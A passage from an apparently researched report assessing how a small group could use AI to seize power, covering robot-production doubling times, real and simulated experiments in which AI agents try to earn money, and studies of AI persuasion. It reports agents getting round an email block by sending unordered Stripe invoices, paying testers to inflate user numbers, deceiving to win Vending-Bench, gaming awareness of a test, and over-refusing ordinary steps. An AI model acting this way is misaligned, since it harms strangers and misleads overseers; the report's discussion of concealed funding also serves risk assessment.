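Binder also calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing labour that costs $30 an hour could pay for itself in six weeks. The arithmetic is right for a robot that never stops, which would do $720 worth of work a day and cover its price in just under 42 days.

Real robots would take longer to pay for themselves, because they stop for repairs and cost money to run. In *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025), Todd estimates that the AI controlling a robot would cost up to $10 an hour at first, though he expects this cost to become negligible within six years. At $10 an hour, payback takes about nine weeks. If the robot costs $100,000, roughly Todd's figure for a present humanoid, payback takes 20 weeks even if the AI is free. These returns are still excellent, which is why investors would rush in.

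A robot may pay for itself in six weeks, but the robot stock would take longer to double. The robot's owner spends the earnings on a second robot from another company's factory, which needs steel, motors and electricity from other firms. Once many owners do this, orders exceed what those firms can supply, and the robot stock can grow only as fast as these supplying industries. That is why Binder's doubling time is about a year. The payback calculation also uses today's wages, which would fall wherever robots became plentiful.

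### Why the first doubling takes years

The von Neumann growth rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Suppose 90 of the toy economy's 100 machines can only bake bread, which people keep eating. The other 10 double in number every year, so after about three and a half years there are 110 of them and 200 machines in total. The total then doubles again in only a year and a half.

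The United States is in a similar position. Machinery makes up 1.1% of its output but would make up 17.1% in the mix of industries that grows fastest, and primary metals would have to rise from 0.6% to 6.7%. Machine tools, which cut and shape parts for other machines, are the scarcest. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the shift industry by industry while keeping people's consumption at its present level. It uses energy production as the best single measure of the economy's size. In the model, energy production first doubles in 4.3 years if machines run as much as they do today. Running them round the clock cuts this to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays bring it back to about four. The second doubling takes roughly half as long as the first.

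Dismantling existing industry for parts would save a few months at most. Most industrial equipment is making things people need, and much of the country's other capital is housing, which can't be used to build factories. This finding applies to a country as a whole, but a single buyer could still expand quickly by taking a larger share of existing machine tools, leaving fewer for everyone else.

### Starting with a thousand robots

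Both models are mainly about economies that already have mines, power stations and millions of machines. A controller with a small start needs many more doublings. The time required is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(target ÷ starting stock). To reach a million robots takes:

| Starting stock | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every year | Doubling every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 robots | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
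| 10,000 robots | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |
| 100,000 robots | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |

Even 1,000 humanoid robots is a lot. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the world made about 16,000 in 2025. A controller who started with 100,000 would have about six times that year's output.

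The ten-year figure is also optimistic, because 1,000 robots cannot reproduce by themselves. *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes an economy in which robot manufacturing is only 1.4% of output. Construction is nearly a fifth, and the rest includes metals, electronics and vehicles. A self-contained start would need small versions of all these industries, and a steelworks or chip factory built at one-thousandth of the normal size would not work as well. A small producer also could not count on the acceleration in Davidson and Hadshar's model, which depends on experience, because going from 1,000 robots to 8,000 adds little to what the world's manufacturers already know.

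So a small automated sector has to live off the larger economy at first. A simplified calculation in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* allows for this. The automated sector reinvests everything it makes and also receives a fixed sum from outside each year:

*dK/dt* = *rK* + *sY*

*K* is the sector's capital, *r* the von Neumann growth rate, *Y* the output of the ordinary economy, and *s* the share of that output that investors put into the sector. Total output doubles in about five years if they invest 13% of US output, about what the country now spends on buildings and equipment, and in about twelve years if they invest 0.1%.

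A very large company could spend 0.1% of US output, which is about $30 billion a year. If *r* is 0.6, each further tenfold cut in investment adds nearly four years to the time needed to match the US economy. A group with $30 million a year would therefore need well over twenty years, even on the false assumption that its first few machines multiply as efficiently as a national industry.

### Buying a car plant

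Buying robots saves the time that existing robots would take to build them. If the number of robots doubles every year, a controller who starts with 1,000 and buys another 99,000 skips more than six years of growth. Buying a factory can save even more time, because the factory adds robots every year whether or not the robots build anything.

Denain and Rivière estimate that a robot factory could make about 0.09 humanoids per square foot each year, compared with 0.1 vehicles for a car factory. At those rates, a plant that makes 300,000 cars a year might make 270,000 robots a year after conversion. It would produce a million in under four years, plus the six to ten months they allow for converting an American plant.

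Todd gets a much higher figure by comparing weights. A car weighs about 1,500 kilograms and a robot about 80. If half the capacity carries over, the same plant can make nine robots in place of each car, or 2.8 million a year. He applies this to the world's 90 million cars a year and concludes that converted factories might make about a billion robots a year within five years. Without converted factories, output that doubled every year would take 17 years to grow from 10,000 robots a year to a billion. The estimate based on floor space looks safer for a single plant, since a robot has far more small, precise joints than a car and much less sheet metal.

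Those joints also limit what the owner of one plant could do. Each needs a reducer, a gearbox that lets a small motor move a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world now makes enough reducers for about 500,000 humanoids a year, if no other industry used any. Our single car plant would need more than half of them. They think reducer output could rise ten- to thirtyfold by 2030 if demand suddenly soared, but other people would own those factories and could sell to other buyers or refuse to sell to the plant's owner.

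Governments have converted existing industry on a far larger scale. Denain and Rivière report that yearly growth in American fighter production went from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold in the Second World War. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on a forum copy of *How quickly could robots scale up?*, guesses that combat aircraft output rose about tenfold in the first year or two and then roughly doubled each year. Synthetic rubber was harder, because American production started from almost nothing and took four years to become a full industry, despite huge government spending. A wartime president could order such a conversion, but a company has to pay for it, and a secret group cannot do it without an innocent explanation.

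### People who are still needed

The models assume that machines can do every job in the production chain. The economists Jones and Tonetti instead base their model of automation on the intuition that production has "weak links". Every task in the model is essential, so total output stays finite even if some tasks are done in infinite amounts. For example, a factory with a million robot welders still stops if nobody can repair the power supply.

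Binder replies that a few hard-to-automate tasks would slow growth less than one might think. If humans must still do one task in twenty, workers from the other nineteen can move to it. Production could then grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, and by then engineers would probably have automated the remaining task. This is a good answer for a country, provided that people can retrain. It is less useful to a controller who wants no human workers because they might refuse orders or reveal secrets, since a company that automates 95% of 10,000 jobs still has 500 people in its factories.

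In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI could do without people. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, thinks that within ten years AI will more likely than not be able to maintain and expand itself without any humans. Lee, a journalist, gives this less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median guess is fifty. He points out that a robot that breaks down every week is too expensive to use, and that a robot may do 99% of the work in a Chilean mine but still need a person for the last 1%. He also suspects that much of the knowledge that keeps a chip factory running is in its staff's heads, and says that if all these workers vanished, restarting the factories could take decades.

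Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this kind of knowledge because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could work out the rest from textbooks and by trial and error. Her answer is more convincing about knowledge than about repairs, which also need durable parts and a person or robot on site. But a controller doesn't need machines that could keep running after humanity was gone. Lee himself thinks AI could run a society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he doubts people would put up with it. They might accept a milder version from an employer who paid well, if the work looked ordinary.

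### Prices, suppliers and diminishing returns

If strong AI became widely available tomorrow, thousands of firms would want robot factories at once. Binder expects them to bid against one another for machinery and construction workers, making physical goods more expensive at first. A controller with exclusive access would face less of this competition, because nobody else would yet know how much an automated factory was worth. But once rivals noticed the profits, machine tool prices would rise.

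Raw materials matter less over a few doublings. Mining is only about 1% of output in Binder's model, so even large cost increases barely slow growth. Oil is the exception, because cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, and an economy that switched to solar and nuclear power at today's costs would take closer to two years to double. Davidson and Hadshar similarly argue that robots can double every year even if a mine takes three years to build, as long as builders start eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the one before. Those mines have to be ordered three years before the robots need the metal, which is easier for a national planner than for a buyer of ore.

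Some economists doubt that growth would stay exponential. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* points out that models of this kind depend on an exact assumption. If doubling capital always doubles output, exponential growth continues forever, but if it adds even slightly less, diminishing returns eventually slow growth. If output rises as capital to the power 0.95, growth after a thousandfold expansion of capital still runs at 71% of its original rate. With a power of 0.8, it falls to a quarter, which would be a serious slowdown. The objection is decisive against endless exponential growth, but a controller needs only the first few doublings.

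Assuming fixed production methods makes the models' growth estimates too low. Binder's main calculation keeps the methods of 2017, when labour was expensive. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* drops offices and driver's cabs, uses cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and brings back older methods that need more labour and less machinery. Its central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months. Delays reduce the gain from better methods. If *a* is the growth rate without delay and *τ* is the delay, the actual growth rate *g* satisfies *g* = *ae*^(−*gτ*). With a half-year delay, raising *a* from 1 to 2 per year cuts the doubling time from about twelve months to a little over seven, rather than to six.

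Single buyers also face a problem that the models leave out. The third part excludes multi-year order backlogs for turbines and transformers because it treats them as queues rather than building time. That is reasonable for a country, which can build more turbine factories until the queue disappears. A controller has to wait, pay for a place near the front, or make the turbines, which means acquiring another industry. Vinding observes in *When Machines Improve Machines* that even the largest technology companies are a tiny part of the world economy and depend on it entirely.

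Advanced chips may be the worst case. A reader commenting on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that chip production could well be the main bottleneck because it is complex and has long lead times. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital needed and that an economy arranged for growth would build more capacity in advance. He conceded that he had not studied chips in detail and that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger industry in his tables. A controller who is not already a major chip buyer depends on Binder being right and on chip makers being willing to sell.

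### A country, a company and a conspiracy

The models are most informative about countries. Binder notes that if two equal economies both double every year and one starts two years earlier, it has four times the other's output. It could then build far more of every weapon. On Forethought's podcast, Davidson and MacAskill ask whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined. This is arithmetically possible, since a country with a quarter of world output that doubled every year would overtake the others in about 19 months if their output stayed constant. But it would first have to spend several years rebuilding its industry, and the others would have to fail to copy it.

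An industrial explosion could give a head of state the hardware to dominate other countries and eventually, as Binder warns, to do without citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. But the first doubling takes about four years, so a president who means to seize power next year gains little from it and could much more readily use the existing army.

A large company could take a leading part in the same boom without reproducing the whole economy, as long as others will sell to it. Binder argues that regulation would struggle to stop the boom altogether, because a state or country that banned the robots would see its neighbours grow rich. That protects the industry but not any one owner, since a government can welcome robot factories and still break up, tax or seize the company that has most of them.

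The growth described in these models would help least if a conspiracy had only a few million dollars. The conspiracy would have to keep an advantage in AI for ten years or more while its machines multiplied, and keep trading with people who might at any point find out what the machines were for. Its best chance is a plan that needs far fewer machines. Forethought's coup scenario uses thousands of drones, and Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16 million in 2025, so getting a few thousand would not require an industrial explosion.

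## Experiments in which AI agents try to earn money

A controller who can't wait ten years for a thousand robots to multiply needs money to buy machines from other people. To test whether AI can earn it, several groups have given AI agents a small budget and told them to make a profit. An *AI agent* is an AI system that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser, email or a bank account. Agents now do well in a simulated business, but they have mostly lost money with real customers.

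### Vending machines, simulated and real

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates running a vending machine in San Francisco for a year. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the site. It looks for suppliers, haggles with them by email, restocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

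The best score roughly doubled in nine months. In February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with just over $8,000, as Futurism reported. By mid-November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached $16,484 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra $15,515, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026).

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a short guide to the test, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn far more, about $63,000. How soon AI reaches that level depends on how the trend continues. Andon Labs fits a straight line that rises by $822 a month. At that rate, it would take almost five years from November's best score. If scores instead keep doubling every nine months, it would take about a year and a half.

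Newer models don't always earn more. Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November, ranks only twelfth with $9,628. It recognized the test and recalled details from the paper describing it, so it treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question. According to 新智元, it also placed orders too small for a bulk discount and paid about 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to this timidity, since the model also bargained weakly and lost track of things. A simulated score is a less reliable measure of earning ability when the agent knows that no real money is at stake.

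Anthropic and Andon Labs have also tested an AI agent in a real shop. In Project Vend, which Anthropic first described in June 2025, a Claude agent nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in the company's office. It chose the stock, set the prices, and could pay Andon Labs' staff by the hour to fill the shelves. The first phase lost money. For the second, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius a way to collect payment before ordering, and put an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash in charge of Claudius. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. The shop expanded to three cities and had few loss-making weeks, though customers could still talk the agents into bad deals.

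The sums were small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports total sales of a little over $14,000 across seven machines, before costs. An office shop is also an unusually easy business to start, because somebody else has arranged the site and the customers already work in the building, so Claudius never had to make the shop known to strangers.

### Finding a customer

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, removes that advantage. Three frontier models each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours. Faisal (2026) describes the set-up in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. Each business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, web hosting, email and a browser, and the agent could delegate work to other agents. Humans were not supposed to help. Andon Labs banned unrequested messages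 to strangers and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. The product also had to be something a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

All fifteen businesses lost money:

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Revenue | $698 | $0 | $128 |
| Average loss per business | $203 | $89 | $256 |
| Largest loss | $503 | $254 | $311 |

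Fable found demand for its services, selling builders reports on whether their plans met energy codes and families same-day funeral programmes. But it couldn't reach buyers cheaply enough to make a profit. Its energy-code business took $316 from four sales and lost $134, so it must have spent about $450, or $112 for each $79 order. The funeral business spent about $420 for each $169 order.

All twelve sales came through Google Ads. Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, while Faisal says about 4% is typical for human-run businesses. At 4%, Fable would have made about 26 sales instead of 11. Its revenue would have been about $1,640 against costs of $1,710, assuming that the extra orders cost nothing to fill. Coming that close to breaking even supports Andon Labs' view that frontier models can't yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close. However, with only eleven sales,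 Fable's true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 3%.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) suggests that AI agents would still struggle to earn money if the ban on cold outreach were dropped. In this test, published in September, each of seven models got $300, an unrestricted computer, and 72 hours to make as much money as it could. They sent 2,797 emails. Their websites drew 11 genuine visitors, and nobody bought anything. The only payment was $5 that xAI's Grok 4.5 paid itself.

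Better writing may not stop strangers from ignoring such messages. *52% of professionals delete cold outreach unread, Firmable finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports a survey of 1,009 full-time workers. Just over half delete cold messages without reading them, so the quality of the pitch makes no difference to them. Another 30% skim and then discard the messages, and 1% almost always reply. The survey also found that 61% distrust pitches written by AI, so a controller would want to hide that an AI wrote them.

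Starting with a finished product did not help much either. In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, an OpenAI model took over a working iPhone app with 61 users. After 24 hours, the app had 66 users and no new revenue. The agent could program well and found several things to improve, but it spent most of the day looking for somewhere to advertise. Bot detectors blocked it from Reddit and Product Hunt, and login errors stopped it from buying ads from Apple and Meta. It got further by emailing the founder of a patients' forum, who agreed to post about the app for it.

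A human controller could have removed several of these obstacles in an afternoon by signing up for the accounts and giving the AI the passwords. The tests measure whether AI can earn money alone, which is harder than earning it with a person's help. Even a helpful controller can't build a reputation that quickly, though, and a three-day-old shop with no reviews has to pay to attract nearly every visitor.

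### Too careful and not careful enough

GPT-6.2 Astra came first in Make Me a Million-Bench because it did the least. By Faisal's account, it spent just $65 on advertising for each business, refused to accept websites' terms on the businesses' behalf, and asked for human help 21 times. It also read the delivery rule so literally that it turned paying customers away. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Andon Labs remarked that Astra had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable, a conclusion based more on pessimism than on data. In a sense Astra was right, since a business that spent nothing would have beaten all fifteen. A ranking by profit over three days favours inaction, but a founder who expects to lose money for a year before earning any would have to behave quite differently.

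Agents were often idle in Bottleneck Labs' test too. Almost every agent put itself to sleep for most of the three days, and Meta's Muse slept for more than 40 hours in a row.

Other agents were not cautious enough. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 built a service that audits software projects, and emailed the projects' owners until the email companies blocked it. It got round the block through the payment company Stripe, which sends an email whenever a seller issues an invoice, and billed strangers $12,350 in 50 invoices for work they had not ordered. Grok 4.5 annoyed job seekers by emailing them about a résumé service, then sent $81 in invoices when it reached its own email limit. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices. In the test with the iPhone app, the agent paid 50 testers a total of $99.50 to inflate its user count.

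Misconduct is more profitable in simulation than in the real world. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models, which had deceived others to win, but earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, which followed in June, moved back toward the earlier models' behaviour. Simulated suppliers don't sue or post warnings, whereas the real job seekers whom Grok emailed complained publicly within the three days of the test.

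Removing an AI's scruples might not make its controller rich. A model that accepts terms of service and invents a birth date when a form requires one will get more done. Gemini 4 Neon completed tasks this way that the other two models passed to a human, but it still finished last. Petty fraud also draws complaints and gets accounts closed, which is a problem for a controller who needs to stay unnoticed. This reasoning doesn't extend to outright theft, which doesn't require customers.

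### Trading and freelance work

Financial markets look like a better place for a controller to start, because a trader can find buyers without advertising and see results within minutes. In October and November 2025, the start-up Nof1 ran a contest called Alpha Arena, in which it gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency futures. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and DeepSeek's model about 5%. The other four lost money, and OpenAI's GPT-5 lost more than half of its $10,000.

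This is very weak evidence in either direction. The contest lasted two and a half weeks, and the models traded with borrowed money, which magnifies the effect of luck. How long a test needs to be depends on the strategy's *Sharpe ratio*, *S*, which is its average yearly return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the return typically varies from year to year. After *T* years, the evidence that the strategy beats chance is about *S* × √*T* standard errors, and statisticians usually want at least two. A very good fund with a ratio of 2 therefore needs about a year of results to meet that standard, and an ordinary fund with a ratio of 0.5 needs about sixteen years. To meet it in two and a half weeks, a strategy would need a ratio above 9.

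Public trading contests are also biased, because anyone who owns an AI that reliably beats the market has a strong incentive to use it in secret. The best trading systems are therefore the least likely to appear on a leaderboard, and repeated failures in public contests are only weak evidence that no such system exists.

Freelance work lets an AI sell its labour directly. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer test of February 2025 collected programming jobs for which clients had paid freelancers $1 million in total. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed about $400,000 worth. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published that October, covered a wider range of work in 240 projects, including architecture, video and product design. Judges decided that a reasonable client would accept the best agent's work on 2.5% of the projects.

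Both tests are older than the models in Make Me a Million-Bench, so those percentages are weak evidence of what agents could do now. The tests also left out the step where the shopkeepers failed, because the researchers supplied the jobs and the agents didn't have to win clients. But a freelancer with a good record does get repeat work, and a controller could use an account or agency that already has one. Freelance work is probably the safest first income for a small group with strong AI and little cash, because it is legal and ordinary, and clients pay for each job.

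### What three days can show

The experiments are short and small. A new shop usually needs months to appear in search results and build up repeat business, which it can't do in 77 hours. The $1,000 budget rules out products that cost more than that to develop, and the delivery rule excludes most products that take time to make. Andon Labs also ran its test at the start of the Christmas season, when demand is far from typical. A superhuman AI would also have only three days, but it could presumably write better advertisements, choose better products, and notice within an hour that a campaign was losing money.

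In other ways the tests favoured the agents. Somebody else arranged the bank accounts and payment services, and Andon Labs left computing costs out of the results. Bottleneck Labs' seven agents used about $2,800 of computing and lost $360 from their accounts. The computing cost $400 per agent over three days, a rate of nearly $50,000 a year. Even the estimated earnings from a human strategy for a vending machine would barely cover that. A controller who owns the chips pays less, but gives up what customers would have paid to use them.

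In these tests, selling things was harder than making them. Agents built working websites, services and software within hours, but then had nobody to sell them to. More intelligence helps less directly with selling, because buyers have to notice an offer before its quality matters. Still, the agents were close to making a profit. To do so, Fable needed to turn about two and a half times as many clicks into sales, and the best vending score doubled in nine months. AI may no longer be losing money on such businesses in a year or two.

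If an AI agent could run a small business at a profit, a controller could run thousands of these businesses. If one made $100 every three days, 10,000 would make $1 million in the same time. But they would bid against one another for the same advertisements, and a payment company would probably notice 10,000 new merchants with similar websites, so one profitable business doesn't show that a controller could make a fortune this way.

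### From $1,000 to $1 billion

Turning $1,000 into $1 billion takes about 20 doublings, and reaching $1 trillion takes ten more. Gemini 4 Carbon turned $500 into $16,484 in a simulated year of running a vending machine, about five doublings. It wouldn't keep growing at that rate, which would bring it to $1 billion in just over four years, because one vending machine sells only to people who walk past it. After a year the owner would need more machines in worse places, and then some other business.

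Trading has a similar limit, because a large purchase drives up the price that the buyer pays. Across many markets, researchers have found that this cost grows roughly with the square root of the size of the trade. Suppose an AI correctly predicts that a share will rise by 1%, and that buying $1 million of it costs 0.1% in worse prices. If *Q* is the amount in millions of dollars, the gain on each dollar is 1% − 0.1% × √*Q*:

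| Size of trade | Cost from moving the price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.10% | $9,000 |
| $25 million | 0.50% | $125,000 |
| $44 million | 0.66% | $148,000 |
| $64 million | 0.80% | $128,000 |
| $100 million | 1.00% | nothing |

Trades earn less as they grow beyond $44 million. If the AI finds a thousand such opportunities a year, it makes at most $148 million from them, however much capital it has. A small account can double every few weeks, but doubling $1 billion takes nearly seven years.

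Better forecasts raise the limit a lot. If the AI can predict a 2% rise, the best trade is four times as large and the profit eight times as large. This is the strongest reason to think superhuman AI could make far more from trading than any current fund. However, its profits are mostly other traders' losses, and traders who keep losing to the same buyer will charge it more or stop dealing with it. Very large positions are also hard to hide, because a buyer of more than 5% of a listed American company generally has to disclose the stake.

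Rivals also copy profitable strategies. The economists David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff studied 97 published patterns that had predicted share prices and found in 2016 that the returns from using them were 58% lower after publication. A controller would not publish its strategies, but other traders can sometimes infer a strategy from its effect on prices. If they have strong AI too, they will find many of the same patterns on their own.

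Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund, perhaps the most successful in history, illustrates the limit on how much money a trading strategy can handle. Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 history of the firm, *The Man Who Solved the Market*, puts the fund's average return from 1988 to 2018 at 66% a year before fees. At that rate, $1 million would have grown to more than $6 trillion. The fund's actual trading profits were about $100 billion, because Renaissance pays out the gains instead of letting the fund grow far beyond $10 billion. Medallion has long been closed to outside investors. The funds Renaissance runs for them can hold much more money but perform much worse. In 2020, when Medallion gained 76%, the largest of them lost about a fifth of its value.

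A limit of this size may not matter much to a controller. At today's prices, $10 billion would pay for several times the world's yearly output of humanoid robots, so the controller would run out of robots to buy before running out of money. But under this limit, trading could not finance an industrial explosion across a whole country, which would take trillions of dollars.

### Products nobody else can make

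Someone who invents a useful product isn't limited in the same way. A trader who buys a mispriced share uses up the opportunity, but selling a new medicine to one patient doesn't make the next less willing to pay. Buyers also gain from the deal, so they come back. In 2024, Novo Nordisk's sales of medicines based on one molecule, semaglutide, exceeded $25 billion, over twice the capital in the Medallion fund. An AI that could invent one such product could presumably invent others.

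Profits from an invention are limited by how much people can spend and how long others take to copy it. Patents delay copying, but they also make the design public. Most physical products also need more than a good design to succeed, as EMI found with its scanner. Novo Nordisk needed years of clinical trials, regulators' approval, factories and a sales force before semaglutide earned anything, and an AI that designed an equally good molecule in a week would still have to wait for the trials. Software avoids most of this, and a good program can reach millions of people within months, but rivals with strong AI could write a similar one in days. The largest profits from software would therefore go to a controller with exclusive access to such AI, and would shrink once others had it too.

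A controller without factories or a sales force could also sell inventions to companies that have them. Drug makers regularly pay large sums up front for promising molecules discovered by others. The inventor gives up much of the eventual profit but is paid years before the product goes on sale. Such deals would also attract little suspicion, since small laboratories routinely sell patents to large companies.

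## Experiments on persuasion and what recruiting allies would take

A controller with money can hire engineers and rent offices, but will find it harder to recruit officers who will ignore the constitution or officials who will process an unlawful decree. In experiments, AI already changes people's opinions more than expert human persuaders do, at least in written conversation. Nobody has tested whether it can persuade people to do something risky, secret and illegal, as joining a coup usually is.

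### Opinions on a hundred-point scale

Most of the experiments follow the same design. A paid participant rates their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chats with an AI that argues for one side, and then rates the statement again. The researchers compare the result with that of a control group who had no such conversation.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments and reported it in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which *Science* published later that year. They had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by almost 12 points. Talking with GPT-4o moved people 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of those conversations remained.

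Opinions of presidential candidates are harder to move. In late summer 2024, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with a bot for about six minutes, in an experiment published in *Nature* in December 2025. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, a pro-Trump bot moved Harris voters almost four points toward Trump, and a pro-Harris bot moved Trump voters about 2.3 points toward Harris. The effects were weaker but persisted a month later, and few people changed how they planned to vote. The researchers also tested 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections, and opinions there moved by roughly ten points.

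Whether AI persuades better than people depends on the AI and the people. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz takers for right answers and paid human persuaders for steering them to a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for 67.5% of the time, and the answer humans argued for 59.9% of the time. When that answer was wrong, they chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with humans. In a follow-up, the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 was no more persuasive than humans overall but was still better at misleading people. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled a small number of earlier studies and found practically no difference between AI and humans.

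In 2026, stronger models faced much stronger opponents. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited international debating champions and professional canvassers, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. They also held a tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and kept roughly the best tenth. The AI moved opinions by about 13 points, well ahead of every group:

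| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinions | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best of the public, from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching lasted eight hours and showed debaters what the AI would have said in their place. Even so, no individual debater reliably beat the AI's average. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human.

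Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was too small to detect. A controller who won over an ally this way would have to keep talking to them or get their help quickly.

### Many claims, some of them false

The models persuaded mainly by supplying facts, or statements that looked like facts. In the 2025 experiment with 19 models, telling a model to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Telling it to appeal to people's moral values worked less well than the plain instruction. Giving the model personal information about its listener added less than one point, which is surprising given how often people worry about AI tailoring propaganda to each voter.

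AI can produce these claims much faster than a person. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. Across the 2025 experiment, 81% of claims were accurate, but for the most persuasive version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts. David Rand, who worked on both the *Science* and *Nature* papers, told Science News that a model that has to keep supplying facts eventually runs out of good ones. Lying did not help in itself, since one model that Hackenburg and colleagues told to invent evidence became no more persuasive. Listeners in the contest with debaters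 could barely tell which persuaders had made false claims.

A person who catches an AI in a mistake becomes harder to persuade. In the quiz experiment, people who had confidently rejected a wrong answer from Claude went along with Claude 60.5% of the time afterwards, down from 72.6%. Liu and colleagues found no such drop for human persuaders. Recruiting an officer could take months, which would give the officer many chances to check the AI's claims.

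### From an opinion to an act

AI can also get people to act, at least when the act is small. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could get British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. People could also raise money for the cause by clicking on a screen up to 100 times, but the AI added only 2.3 clicks on average, and that result depended partly on a single petition.

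*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports that AI-written appeals for donations outperformed human ones. One experiment compared AI with canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Talking with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while talking with a canvasser raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

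The effect of AI persuasion varies with the subject and with what people are asked to do. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Talking to the AI about public policy made people more willing to sign a petition than reading a set of cards did, but it did not make them donate more. Talking to the AI led people to risk more of their bonus only when the subject was investment. Telling the model to use guilt, fear and similar tactics raised the share of its replies that contained them from 8.8% to 30.3%, but did not make it more effective on policy.

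Across the petition experiments, the models and methods that changed the most opinions were not the ones that collected the most signatures, and arguing from facts about the issue collected the fewest. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. This suggests that an AI would be better at getting a controller's sympathizers to act than at persuading a loyal officer to join a plot.

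Signing a petition is still very different from joining a plot. The petitions were legal, nobody had to keep them secret, and the people who gave money lost at most a few pounds. A recruit to a coup would have to deceive colleagues, perhaps for months, and could end up in prison. No ethics board would approve a direct test. The best argument that the results carry over is that a controller doesn't need to persuade the average person. An AI that fails with 99 officers out of 100 might still find the one it needs, if the other 99 keep quiet.

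An AI might also achieve more over a longer acquaintance than in a few minutes' chat. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) reviews research in which users of companion chatbots came to trust them more and tell them more about themselves. In one of the studies it covers, a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, people who trusted the chatbot more at the start became more emotionally dependent on it. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to talk to the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for three weeks, and examined their social health and relationships. Both trials were about feelings and relationships, so they tell us little about what people would risk for a chatbot they were fond of.

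### Why an officer joins

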